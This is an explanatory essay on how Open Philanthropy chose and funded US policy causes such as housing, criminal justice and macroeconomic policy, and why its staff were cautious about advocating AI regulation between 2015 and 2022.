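# Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy grants and its caution about AI policy before 2023

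## Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the ways a funder can influence policy

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that has spent most of its existence helping Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune. It is the largest funder linked to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. From 2014 it funded advocacy on US housing, criminal justice, immigration and macroeconomic policy. In 2015 it also began to fund work on the risks of artificial intelligence, but its staff thought it was too early to press for AI regulation, and it mostly funded research, training and advice in this area.

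Alexander Berger, who ran the US policy grants before becoming chief executive, describes both the policy advocacy and the caution about AI in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In housing, Berger made small early grants to groups such as California YIMBY, part of the "yes in my backyard" movement for more homebuilding. These grants were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder. In AI, the early money went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres. Berger attributes this to the AI field being tiny and lacking both people and a clear strategy. The field's size cannot fully explain the difference, because Berger says housing also had "almost no organizers and advocates". But housing did have a good number of academics who already believed that zoning rules pushed up prices.

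### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities backed by strong evidence to donors who had no time to check for themselves. Moskovitz and Tuna set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. In *Our Story*, they recall that most people advised them to follow their passions, which did not help them much. An early conversation with Karnofsky helped more. He told them about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that a little iodine in table salt prevents, and they began to wonder how many similar problems existed.

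The joint project that followed, GiveWell Labs, could consider any cause. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it started in 2011, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, dropped the word "Project" in late 2019 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its director of communications wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of that time it worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", though it always hoped to advise other donors too.

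Open Philanthropy split from GiveWell partly because its leaders expected controversy. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that GiveWell had a reputation for thorough and relatively uncontroversial work, while Open Philanthropy did "significantly more debatable work" that might damage that reputation.

US policy and AI belonged to different parts of the organisation. The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, a profile from the months before the couple planned to announce their first focus areas, lists US policy, global catastrophic risks, international aid and science as four separate "buckets". AI came under catastrophic risks. The division later extended to the organisation's leadership. *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, records that Karnofsky and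 Berger were co-chief executives. Karnofsky ran AI and biosecurity, while Berger ran global health and wellbeing, where the US policy work had developed. The two attitudes to government may therefore have been held partly by different people. The arrangement changed in July 2026, when, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), a single manager took over US AI policy, the fund for economic growth and innovation, and government relations.

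### How the funder chose what to support

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving (2025) illustrates these criteria with lead poisoning. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and lead causes around a million deaths a year. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money a problem already attracts. Lead attracted only $10–15 million a year before the organisation set up a dedicated fund. Tractability is how much progress extra money can bring. In Bangladesh, the food safety authority acted after a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric. A follow-up study found blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 per cent.

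These tests help a funder choose a cause, but not what to fund within it. A problem can be important, neglected and open to progress while nobody yet knows which law would help, and research may then be a better use of money than a campaign. A funder can also track blood lead levels from year to year, but cannot observe a small fall in the probability of a catastrophe. When results are this hard to measure, Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparison and on intermediate goals that staff expect to improve the final outcome.

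The other idea that shaped the grants was hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will fail, because a few large successes can make up for the failures. Suppose one grant is certain to prevent 100 deaths and another of the same size has a 5 per cent chance of preventing 2,000. Each prevents 100 on average, so a funder who cares only about the average will be indifferent between them. This reasoning made Open Philanthropy willing to back projects with a more than 90 per cent chance of failure. The usual example is the Rockefeller Foundation's investment in agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, the great rise in food production in poor countries in the mid-twentieth century.

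A funder that practises hits-based giving can accept failed grants and still be very cautious about causing harm, including through AI regulation. The arithmetic above assumes that a failed grant loses only the money spent on it. But a policy campaign can also succeed and do harm, by winning a law that makes matters worse, and that loss can exceed the grant. Open Philanthropy's staff tried to consider a project's worst plausible outcome as well as its best.

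### The range of policy work

In *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky placed policy among the major categories of philanthropy that GiveWell was "least well suited to understand". After some months of study, GiveWell published *The role of philanthropic funding in politics* in October 2013, with a rough list of the ways funding can influence policy. The list runs from paying for studies to paying for election campaigns. With one addition, it can be used to rank grants from the least direct to the most direct.

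Academic research is the least direct way for a funder to influence policy. It may change what experts believe, but lawmakers may not follow. Think tanks work more directly, turning ideas into proposals that a government could adopt and sometimes into compromises between interest groups. GiveWell quoted an essay on the 2010 US health reform that credited advocacy groups and think tanks with settling the outlines of the policy well in advance. Foundations had also spent years paying for round tables with groups that could have blocked the reform, including small businesses.

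GiveWell's 2013 list of ways to influence policy does not include training people and placing them in government or policy jobs, but by July 2021 Open Philanthropy was recruiting for its own Technology Policy Fellowship. The closest entry on the list is long-term investment in networks of like-minded people, such as the Federalist Society, which brings together conservative lawyers. By funding a fellowship, the funder bets that capable people will make better decisions later, when the right decision is clearer, without committing to any particular law. Such grants are a form of field-building, which increases the number of people and institutions able to work on a subject.

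Public campaigns come next and include organising residents or members, running petitions, seeking press coverage and bringing lawsuits. Lawsuits can change the law directly and give campaigners leverage over officials. Lobbying is direct work with lawmakers on specific legislation. GiveWell preferred to see it as a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists supply expertise and arguments to politicians who already share their aims, and warned against seeing it as a trade of donations for votes. Electoral work, which means helping candidates win or lose, is the most direct approach.

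Policy advocacy here means work meant to bring about a particular change in law or government practice. It includes campaigns and lobbying but not most research and training. Think tanks fall into both groups. GiveWell noted that some present themselves as neutral sources of analysis, while others exist to promote an ideology. A grantee's name is therefore often a poor guide to what a grant was for.

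GiveWell also described its misgivings about "adversarial philanthropy", giving that takes on opponents. Opponents make success harder and less predictable, and a funder blinded by ideology may push for the wrong thing and do more harm than good by winning. GiveWell weighed these concerns against cases in which one side of a dispute lacks money or organisation for reasons unrelated to merit. American farmers who receive subsidies are well organised, unlike the taxpayers who pay for them. Would-be immigrants have no vote in the country they hope to enter. GiveWell concluded that it would be a mistake to rule out political giving in such cases.

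AI fits one half of that argument well. Coefficient Giving now says that AI companies reap immediate rewards from more capable systems while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne largely by others. GiveWell thought philanthropy could correct this sort of imbalance. The worry about pushing for the wrong thing is harder to set aside, because it was much less obvious in 2015 what to ask for on AI than it is in housing, where a campaigner can ask a city to allow more flats on a given street.

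### What US tax law allows

Tax law determines what policy work each type of organisation may do. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a guide written for Congress, explains the rules for the two categories that matter most here, both named after paragraphs of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), which is a charity, from their taxable income, but they generally can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), which is a social welfare organisation. The table shows how the rules apply to different kinds of policy work.

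| Kind of work | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | Yes | Yes |
| Think-tank analysis | Yes, but arguing for or against legislation can count as lobbying | Yes |
| Training and placing staff | Yes, as education, unless it mainly serves one party | Yes |
| Public campaigns | Yes, but asking people to contact legislators about a bill counts as lobbying | Yes |
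| Lobbying | Only as an insubstantial part of its activities | Without limit, if it serves the organisation's purpose |
| Electoral work | None for or against a candidate; neutral voter registration is allowed | Yes, but not as the main activity |

How much lobbying a US charity may do depends on the measure it chooses. *Measuring lobbying activity*, from the US tax authority, the IRS, gives a formula that lets a charity with annual spending of $2 million spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. A charity of any size that spends more than $1 million on lobbying must pay a 25 per cent tax on the excess. Fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities choose this formula. The rest are subject to a vaguer standard, under which lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do, and courts have accepted shares of between 5 and 20 per cent of spending. Private foundations, which are charities that get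 their money from a few sources such as one family, cannot use the formula and must generally pay a 20 per cent tax on anything they spend on lobbying.

However, the legal meaning of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. It covers attempts to influence legislation, but not nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has asked for, or approaches to a government agency on matters other than legislation. GiveWell's list counts pressing officials over how to interpret a law as lobbying, but tax law lets a charity do a good deal of this freely. A grant to a 501(c)(3) may therefore pay for vigorous advocacy. A group that wants to do more can also run two organisations, a charity for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. The Supreme Court pointed out this option in 1983 when it upheld the limits on lobbying by charities.

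Open Philanthropy chose a legal structure that kept the whole range of ways to influence policy open to it. Karnofsky explained in 2017 that it had become a limited liability company, giving up a tax benefit, because the rules for private foundations would have restricted the time its staff could spend on recipients other than charities. It had already recommended money for a 501(c)(4) to support housing advocacy by Greater Greater Washington, and Karnofsky could imagine recommending contributions to candidates for district attorney who favoured criminal justice reform. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, most grants went through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which donors suggest gifts, but staff could also send recommendations to the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4).

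The same rules applied to housing and AI, so they cannot explain why the funder treated the two differently. They did make the most direct kinds of advocacy more expensive in every cause, because gifts to a 501(c)(4) were not tax-deductible and had to do enough good to make up for the lost deduction.

### Whose caution, and how much of it

"Effective altruists" often disagreed with one another, so asking why they were cautious about AI policy groups together people with different views. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended the grants, and the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Many of the staff belonged to the effective altruism community and had friends among its researchers and grantees, but the wider community had no vote on grants. In 2022 members of the Effective Altruism Forum published long, sharp critiques of the funder's criminal justice and macroeconomic grants, so doubts about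 its policy advocacy extended beyond AI. The staff also disagreed among themselves. Berger, for years the main figure in the US policy work, admits he at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as colleagues believed.

Whether Open Philanthropy was in fact cautious about AI policy before 2023 needs checking. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) states that it had supported work on AI safety, security and governance since 2015. AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, so on this account the funder never stayed out of AI policy altogether. But the term is broad enough to include both an academic paper on international treaties and a campaign for a bill, and Berger was writing when early involvement in AI had become something to be proud of. The grants themselves are better evidence. If the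 AI grants made before 2023 paid for research and training while the housing grants paid for campaigns and lobbying, then the funder was wary of political advocacy on AI rather than of AI policy as a whole. If AI grants also paid for campaigns and lobbying in those years, there is much less caution to explain.

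## How the four US policy causes were chosen

Open Philanthropy's staff chose criminal justice, immigration, macroeconomic policy and housing between 2013 and 2015, while the organisation was still part of GiveWell. They published much of their reasoning at the time, which shows how much they knew about each cause when they began funding it.

Staff could not expect the kind of evidence that GiveWell looked for in charities. Policy campaigns have opponents, so Karnofsky doubted in October 2013 that staff would find any that worked every time. He still thought policy was worth exploring, because governments spend far more than philanthropists and because some problems can't be solved any other way. For example, a charity can do little to help people move to a rich country whose laws keep them out.

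Staff began with the United States mostly for practical reasons. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (May 2014), Karnofsky explained that they lived there, knew the political landscape and could easily meet experts. The country's size and power also made influencing its policies unusually valuable.

### From conversations to a shortlist

The first step was to talk to policy generalists, people who knew how political change happens across many issues. The most influential was Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who had written a history of the conservative legal movement. Karnofsky talked to him for about seven hours, and GiveWell later hired him as a part-time consultant. Teles argued that criminal justice offered the best chance of finding good grants quickly and seeing progress soon. Matt Stoller, a former fellow at the Roosevelt Institute think tank, agreed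 that the politics were favourable. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Matt Stoller on August 27, 2013* (2013), he listed criminal justice among the "downhill" areas, where progress had begun or seemed likely soon.

Teles was less encouraging about immigration. According to GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013), he advised against spending much on lobbying for legislation because he expected Congress to pass an immigration bill within a year or two and then leave the subject alone for about a decade. No such bill became law. Teles had warned that he knew less about immigration than about other topics, but his mistake shows how hard it was even for the funder's main adviser to judge tractability.

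Karnofsky also tried to find out how often philanthropists succeed in changing policy. In GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy*, he concluded that a reasonably good answer might take "an enormous, long-term effort", and staff chose the causes without such an answer.

The next step was to investigate individual causes. Karnofsky (2013) described three levels of investigation in *GiveWell Labs Update*. In a shallow investigation, staff learned what the problem was, what might be done about it and who else was funding work on it. A medium-depth investigation, which usually took five or more conversations, gave them a fair picture of the people in the field and their main disagreements. A deep investigation would probably include grants, because staff thought giving money away would help them learn faster, so a cause could receive some money before anyone had decided to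 adopt it.

By September 2013 staff had a shortlist of seven causes for deep investigation. It included criminal justice and labour mobility (making it easier for people from poor countries to work in rich ones), but not housing or macroeconomic policy. Another candidate was research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. The field was small, which normally counted in a cause's favour, but Karnofsky thought the risks of expanding it "could be substantial" and wanted more investigation before making any grants. Staff were thus wary of field-building in a risky technology two years before they began to fund work on AI.

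### Windows of opportunity and ambitious longshots

In May 2014 Karnofsky explained that staff were comparing causes by importance, tractability and "crowdedness" (the opposite of neglectedness), though they had little confidence that they could measure any of these. They thought they could distinguish enormous issues from reasonably important ones and minor ones, but had limited confidence even in that. On tractability, they could identify causes where change seemed unusually likely or unlikely, but most causes were neither.

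Because the scores were so rough, staff did not add them up. They looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and compared well on the other two with causes that stood out on the same criterion. They could therefore choose a cause with poor political prospects if the stakes were high enough.

In *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, Karnofsky then sorted the causes by the criterion on which they stood out. The "windows of opportunity" stood out on tractability, because politics in these areas was already shifting and a new funder might help shape the result. Criminal justice came first. Marijuana policy was also changing quickly, but Karnofsky expected legalisation to do less good than criminal justice reform. Same-sex marriage was so close to victory that another large funder would probably make little difference.

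The "ambitious longshots" stood out for their importance. Karnofsky ranked labour mobility first and macroeconomic policy second, ahead of foreign aid, climate change and tax, mainly because those two had fewer funders working on them. He had not yet found a longshot with both a clear opening for a philanthropist and a good prospect of tangible progress. He argued for taking one on anyway because the staff's judgements of tractability and crowdedness might be worthless. Perhaps, he reasoned, a committed enough funder can make progress on any cause in the long run, and people can know only the size of the stakes in advance.

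Karnofsky listed housing, in the form of zoning reform, among the "green fields", where almost nobody was working, along with organ donation and the rules that restrict entry to certain occupations. He gave the green fields a lower priority than criminal justice, labour mobility and macroeconomic policy. The housing grants that Berger later described with pride therefore went to a cause that had not been a top priority at first.

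Karnofsky set aside policy on global catastrophic risks, the part of the organisation's work that later included AI. Apart from climate change, staff had not found a clear case in which "a particular policy change seems highly important" for one of the major risks. The US policy causes were partly meant to give staff experience of policy work, so that they would be ready if such a case appeared.

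### The case for each cause

The argument for criminal justice was about timing. Several advisers told staff that a "unique moment" had arrived, and Coefficient Giving's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014) explains why. Tight state budgets made prisons look expensive, crime had been falling, and some conservatives had begun to support a cause previously backed mostly by the left. More than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007, with help from the federal government and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large charity. Staff knew of no equally important area of US policy with a comparable run of new laws. They also thought they could learn a lot about advocacy from this work, because results might come quickly and in many states.

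But if so many states had already acted, others might have followed without Open Philanthropy's money. Staff listed this among their open questions, along with how imprisonment affects crime, and had no firm view on which reforms were best. In *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, Karnofsky (2014) also admitted that some other causes had higher stakes and some were more neglected. He chose to investigate criminal justice first partly because he already had leads on people to fund.

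The first grants in criminal justice were for research. Staff recommended $245,000 for Mark Kleiman, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studied ways to reduce both crime and imprisonment. Another $200,000 went to a project led by Angela Hawken at Pepperdine University to help public officials run their own randomised trials. Staff were also considering $3 million for the Pew team that helped states write reforms.

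Housing had a different kind of case. In Coefficient Giving's *Land Use Reform*, a report from 2015, staff gave four reasons to think that zoning reform was unusually tractable for such an important issue:

- Opponents were organised only locally and as the need arose, though they could be very strong at that level.
- Support came from writers and economists on both the left and the right.
- Some economists thought that a few expensive metropolitan areas accounted for most of the harm, so a campaign would not have to cover the whole country.
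- Reform had potential allies with something to gain. Developers and construction workers would get more business, and public employees' unions might benefit because growing cities collect more tax.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because city governments make most zoning decisions, and local opponents are strong at that level. Staff also pointed out that homeowners may be acting rationally when they block new building, because scarcity protects the value of their homes. One possible solution was to move these decisions to state governments, which neighbourhood groups would find harder to pressure. Staff knew of no one in the United States campaigning for this.

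Staff had spoken to roughly a dozen people about housing by then, and they wrote that they had no strong sense of which policy would help most. Cities could allow denser building or set an overall target for new homes, or the state could take over some of their power. Staff also did not know whether a funder should start local groups, pay for a state campaign or try to build agreement among experts. But all the policies they were considering would lead to more homes, and they believed experts broadly agreed that existing restrictions were harmful. A funder could support a group that wanted more building and let the group work out which rules to oppose.

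Labour mobility had the highest estimated benefits and the worst political prospects. In Coefficient Giving's *Labor Mobility* (2013), staff noted that the public in rich countries generally strongly opposed admitting more migrants. They did not know whether a campaign could change a government's policy or what it would cost, and they were unsure whether more migration would harm anyone. In *David Roodman’s Draft Writeup on Immigration and Current Residents’ Wages*, Karnofsky (2014) presented a review of one of the main worries, that immigrants lower the wages of people already living in a country.

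In macroeconomic policy, the staff's advisers thought that most of the outside pressure on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, came from people worried about inflation, and that few groups spoke up for the unemployed. But Coefficient Giving's *Macroeconomic Policy* (2014) also warns that funding progressive groups could make policy worse in the long term, because they might keep demanding low interest rates after the time had come to raise them.

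Despite this risk, staff soon moved from research to campaigning. In May 2014 Karnofsky expected to pay mainly for better information and new ideas, and to stay out of partisan battles. Ten months later, *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky, 2015) reported that the organisation had given $850,000 to Fed Up, a campaign to make the Federal Reserve pay more attention to jobs. Staff had worked hard to understand the debate over monetary policy before supporting the campaign. They knew how it might do harm and judged the risk worth taking.

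### Advice from outside

On 10 November 2014 staff held a day-long meeting in Washington to test their ideas on academics, campaigners and other funders. Attendees included Teles and Gara LaMarche, a former president of the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies. Open Philanthropy published notes of the discussion without attributing remarks to individuals.

The participants agreed that criminal justice offered unusual political opportunities, but their reactions to funding campaigns against mass incarceration ranged from mixed to negative. When staff asked how to tell whether a campaign was worth funding, they heard that outsiders had no reliable way to judge, and that lobbyists and political operatives often give a misleading picture. The participants were more supportive of putting a lot of money into one or two states.

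Labour mobility appealed to several people because it was bold and unfamiliar. But most were uneasy about at least part of the plan, especially temporary work visas, which they feared would leave migrants open to exploitation. Some found housing promising, while others thought it had too little to do with helping disadvantaged people.

At the end, everyone named the cause they would choose. Several favoured macroeconomic policy and income security, which includes minimum wages and family leave. The group was split on criminal justice because other funders were already increasing their spending on it, and was less enthusiastic about the other causes. Staff considered this advice but still kept labour mobility and housing on their list and did not make income security a priority.

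Participants also liked the idea of fellowships, including places on the staffs of members of Congress. One argument for them was that a funder can bring more people into a field without being an expert in it. Open Philanthropy later took the same approach in AI through its Technology Policy Fellowship.

### The ratings and the search for staff

Staff had hoped to commit to a small number of causes by the end of 2014, with at least one person spending much of their time on each and $5–30 million a year to give away. In March 2015 Karnofsky announced a more flexible plan. Staff would keep a longer list of causes and look for a "big bet", meaning a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million, wherever a strong opportunity came up.

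The public list of priorities accompanying this plan covered 24 causes. Staff updated the version below after making their first hire. In it, a low crowdedness score counts in a cause's favour.

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Crowdedness | Need for a full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice reform | Moderate | Unusual window of opportunity | Moderate | High |
| Labour mobility | Very high | Appears low | Very low | Low |
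| Macroeconomic stabilisation policy | High | Highly uncertain | Low | High |
| Land use reform | Moderate | Highly uncertain | Very low | Low |

Staff chose labour mobility despite thinking its political prospects were poor. Tax policy was the only other cause whose tractability they rated "appears low", and they did not pursue it. Labour mobility was the only one of the 24 causes they rated "very high" for importance. Tractability had little effect on most of the other decisions, since staff marked it "highly uncertain" for 20 of the causes, including housing and macroeconomic policy.

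Karnofsky wanted to hire a specialist in criminal justice to find the best of the many organisations working at every level of government. He also wanted one for macroeconomic policy, because the subject was complicated. In labour mobility and housing, so few people shared the funder's aims that he could not see enough work for a full-time employee. Existing staff would keep in touch with people in these fields and step in if a major opportunity arose. Berger later gave a shortage of people as a reason for caution in AI, but in housing it delayed hiring a specialist without ruling out advocacy grants.

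Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn to run the criminal justice programme in 2015. Sempere (2022) recounts in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* that the organisation described its expansion into the field as largely a "bet on Chloe". Much of the decision about which reforms to support therefore passed to Cockburn, whose judgement the staff trusted more than their own early research. The organisation had some reservations, because she seemed less inclined to use numbers than most of GiveWell's employees.

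### What staff needed to know before funding advocacy

Staff never wrote down a test for deciding which causes' advocacy to fund, and Karnofsky had said in 2013 that he did not expect to formalise such decisions soon. In practice they wanted a cause that stood out on at least one criterion, a general direction for policy, and people they trusted to push for it. They did not insist on knowing which law to pass or how likely a campaign was to succeed.

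Karnofsky seems to have asked for more on catastrophic risks, where he was waiting for a particular policy change that looked highly important. Staff could not name the best zoning reform either, but they at least knew the general direction housing policy should take. They were less sure of the right direction in immigration and macroeconomic policy, where they saw ways a successful campaign might do harm.

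In the planning documents, staff did not explain how they would tell whether an advocacy grant had worked. In the Coefficient Giving report on criminal justice, they praised Pew's record in the states but admitted that they found policy advocacy hard to evaluate rigorously. They also did not say what evidence would persuade them to leave a cause after entering it.

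## What Open Philanthropy wrote about AI and government, 2015 to 2022

When Open Philanthropy's staff began to fund work on AI in 2015, they still had no specific policy change to propose. Over the next few years they gave several reasons for not pressing for regulation. At first they thought it was too early, and then they worried that regulation, or even talk of it, would backfire. By 2020 their main difficulty was that they could not tell which policies would help and which would do harm. Resolving that uncertainty would require investigation, since waiting alone might not be enough.

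### Too early

Open Philanthropy staff set out their first views in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 report based on a shallow investigation. Their two main worries were that people might lose control of a very capable AI system pursuing a badly specified goal, and that AI might be misused, for example by a government using it for social control or as a weapon. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at the technology company Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that advances in military AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers. He thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks, and one of the hardest to address.

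Staff wrote that the risks and the policy options were "poorly understood, and advocating for regulation would be premature". They suggested that a philanthropist could fund education, technical research, or research in law, ethics, economics and policy. They did not suggest an advocacy campaign, but they left the possibility open by including "policy research or advocacy" against misuse among the questions they wanted to investigate further.

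They also considered whether paying for research on AI risk might itself bring on bad regulation. They guessed that it was more likely to prevent it, for three reasons:

- If people thought harder about policy, governments would be less likely to adopt unnecessary rules and more likely to act only when rules were needed.
- Governments might regulate AI whatever funders did, and more attention to the subject could improve the rules.
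- Technical research was especially unlikely to lead to regulation. If computer scientists seemed to be taking the risks seriously, other people might see less need for rules.

Staff offered no evidence for these guesses. The second is hard to reconcile with waiting, because if rules are coming anyway, a funder who stays out of the debate leaves others to shape them. In the third, staff counted weaker demand for regulation as a benefit, but it is one only if regulation is not needed.

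Staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so people working closer to that time might do the most important work, and early efforts might prove redundant. But staff also cited a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do most human jobs within ten years. They also thought a research field might need years to mature. This is a better argument for training researchers early than for passing laws early, because as the technology develops, researchers can change their minds more easily than legislatures can change laws.

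Research to fund was also easy to find. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks to humanity, ran a grant competition in 2015 with money from Elon Musk. It received about 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy's staff saw many researchers asking for money, but no AI policy they wanted to promote.

Staff also had no established group of experts to ask what governments should do about AI, whereas on housing they could consult economists. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled that he had once taken the lack of expert support for worries about AI as a sign that specialists had good counterarguments. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise".

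### Likely to backfire

In 2016 Karnofsky made AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In another 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (which has the same main title as the 2015 report), he put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He thought the stakes were higher than those of any US policy cause Open Philanthropy had taken on, even after allowing for the low probability.

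Although Karnofsky believed the stakes were high, he thought that regulating the AI of the time would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive". It might slow the development of systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad.

He also saw dangers in publicity. If Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about misuse, they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. He believed that efforts to publicize AI risk had already contributed to exaggerated media coverage, which made hasty regulation more likely. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

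Open Philanthropy needed these researchers' goodwill because Karnofsky wanted leading figures in the field to take charge of technical safety work. Staff had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers they did not already know well, and had held 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. A housing campaign could anger homeowners' groups without losing anyone the funder relied on, whereas the people an AI campaign was most likely to annoy included some whom staff hoped to recruit.

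Karnofsky gave no example of a rule that had driven AI research abroad, or of a researcher who had turned against safety work because of talk about regulation. These were plausible fears based on his reading of the field. The argument that regulation would slow useful and mostly harmless systems weakens as systems become more dangerous, but research can move abroad as long as some countries have looser rules than others.

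He still supported some policy work. He thought AI had received so much attention that premature regulation was "already a live risk", so he was interested in funding institutions that could publish credible analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if they argued against regulation for the foreseeable future. He also wanted policy experts to consider different ways transformative AI might arrive and how governments, companies and researchers should respond to each. These experts could work with AI researchers to identify signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely. They might start with nearer-term problems, such as surveillance and drones.

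Karnofsky was thus willing to fund policy work as long as the grantee did not start by demanding regulation. This position was not entirely neutral, because an institute that publicly argued against regulation would also be trying to influence government, and he seemed more comfortable with that than with an institute arguing for it.

In the same post, Karnofsky compared AI to immigration and macroeconomic policy. In all three, he favoured steady support for groups chosen mainly for their leaders and mission, long before anyone could expect results, so poor short-term prospects cannot explain why he treated AI differently. But in macroeconomic policy, Open Philanthropy had also funded Fed Up, a campaign with a clear demand, even though staff knew it might push for the wrong interest rates. Karnofsky did not explain why this risk was acceptable in monetary policy but not in AI. One possible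 reason is that a central bank can reverse a bad interest rate decision within months, while a funder might lose researchers' trust for years after a badly timed AI campaign.

Open Philanthropy still feared premature regulation in January 2019, when it recommended $55 million to start a think tank on security and technology. Its staff wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". They worried that the new centre might encourage such involvement by drawing attention to the subject. They also thought the grant itself might be premature, because the risks were still too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice.

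Open Philanthropy staff recommended the grant anyway. They expected demands for government action to keep growing if AI continued to advance quickly, and thought the effects of that action would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. They wanted officials to have good advice by then, and they believed the centre shared their caution about regulation. Staff had previously worried about early policy work and were now recommending a very large grant for it, but the grant was meant to fund advice.

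### Not knowing what to ask for

Fear of backfiring is a reason for caution only when there is a policy to promote. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about the AI programme he ran at Open Philanthropy, Dewey (2017) described a more basic problem. He distinguished "misalignment" risks, that AI systems would not reliably do what their operators wanted, from "strategic" risks, which concerned how governments and companies would react to the prospect of very powerful AI. University computer science departments already had people with the right skills to work on misalignment, but for work on strategy, Dewey said, "we're not really sure how to build this field".

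A strategist would need to understand geopolitics, AI and the history of technology policy, and Dewey knew of no academic discipline that combined them. He called the funder's activities in this area "pretty scattered and experimental". They were also small. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported about $40 million in AI grants for 2017. Of this, $30 million went to the AI developer OpenAI and $6.5 million to three grants for technical safety research, leaving about $3.5 million for everything else.

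Members of Dewey's audience asked about two possible policies, one of which was slowing AI down. Dewey thought Open Philanthropy had no good way to do this, because there was so much money and pressure behind AI development. He also doubted that slowing down would help, since researchers need fairly capable systems to do much of their safety work.

The other was whether AI developers should publish their research openly. Publishing helps if the main danger is that a small group gains too much power, because it spreads that power around, but it makes matters worse if the main danger is that a single hostile actor could do immense harm. Dewey thought that only detailed work on how different scenarios might unfold could settle the question. "Since we don't know what to do", he said, the funder should develop experts who could do this work.

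Field-building also gave staff something to measure. Dewey pointed out that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future and compare the results, but a funder can see whether a field is growing. A larger field may not make anyone safer, and Dewey accepted that growth might be the wrong goal.

In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky also called field-building the funder's "core intervention" in AI. He said it was very hard to make plans, even over 20 years, around a technology that did not yet exist. On policy, he wanted people to devote their careers to thinking through what would happen if AI suddenly sped up technological progress in some countries before others, and whether governments could prepare agreements in advance.

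Open Philanthropy's staff had chosen criminal justice partly because they saw "an opportunity to win". By 2018, Karnofsky could point to a bipartisan bill in Illinois that he believed was partly due to Open Philanthropy's money. The only sign of progress he offered in AI was that more people were doing safety research.

But some of the contrast reflects his general view of how philanthropy changes policy. In the same interview he said that funders often have more influence by developing ideas over many years than by backing candidates at an election, though he admitted this was extremely hard to measure. Even if he had been less worried about regulating AI, he would probably have wanted to start with ideas and people. In criminal justice, the funder also supported campaigns.

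### Intermediate goals and sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy's most developed argument for caution came in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), by Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grants. He began with a success from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on what might happen to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country broke up. The task force's report impressed the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, helped draft the law the senators introduced later that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

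Muehlhauser therefore knew that a modest amount of philanthropic money could quickly lead to a valuable law. But the senators had a clear goal of keeping Soviet weapons and materials out of the wrong hands. Muehlhauser had no comparably clear goal for AI, and he said he was not telling the story to suggest that AI arms control was urgent.

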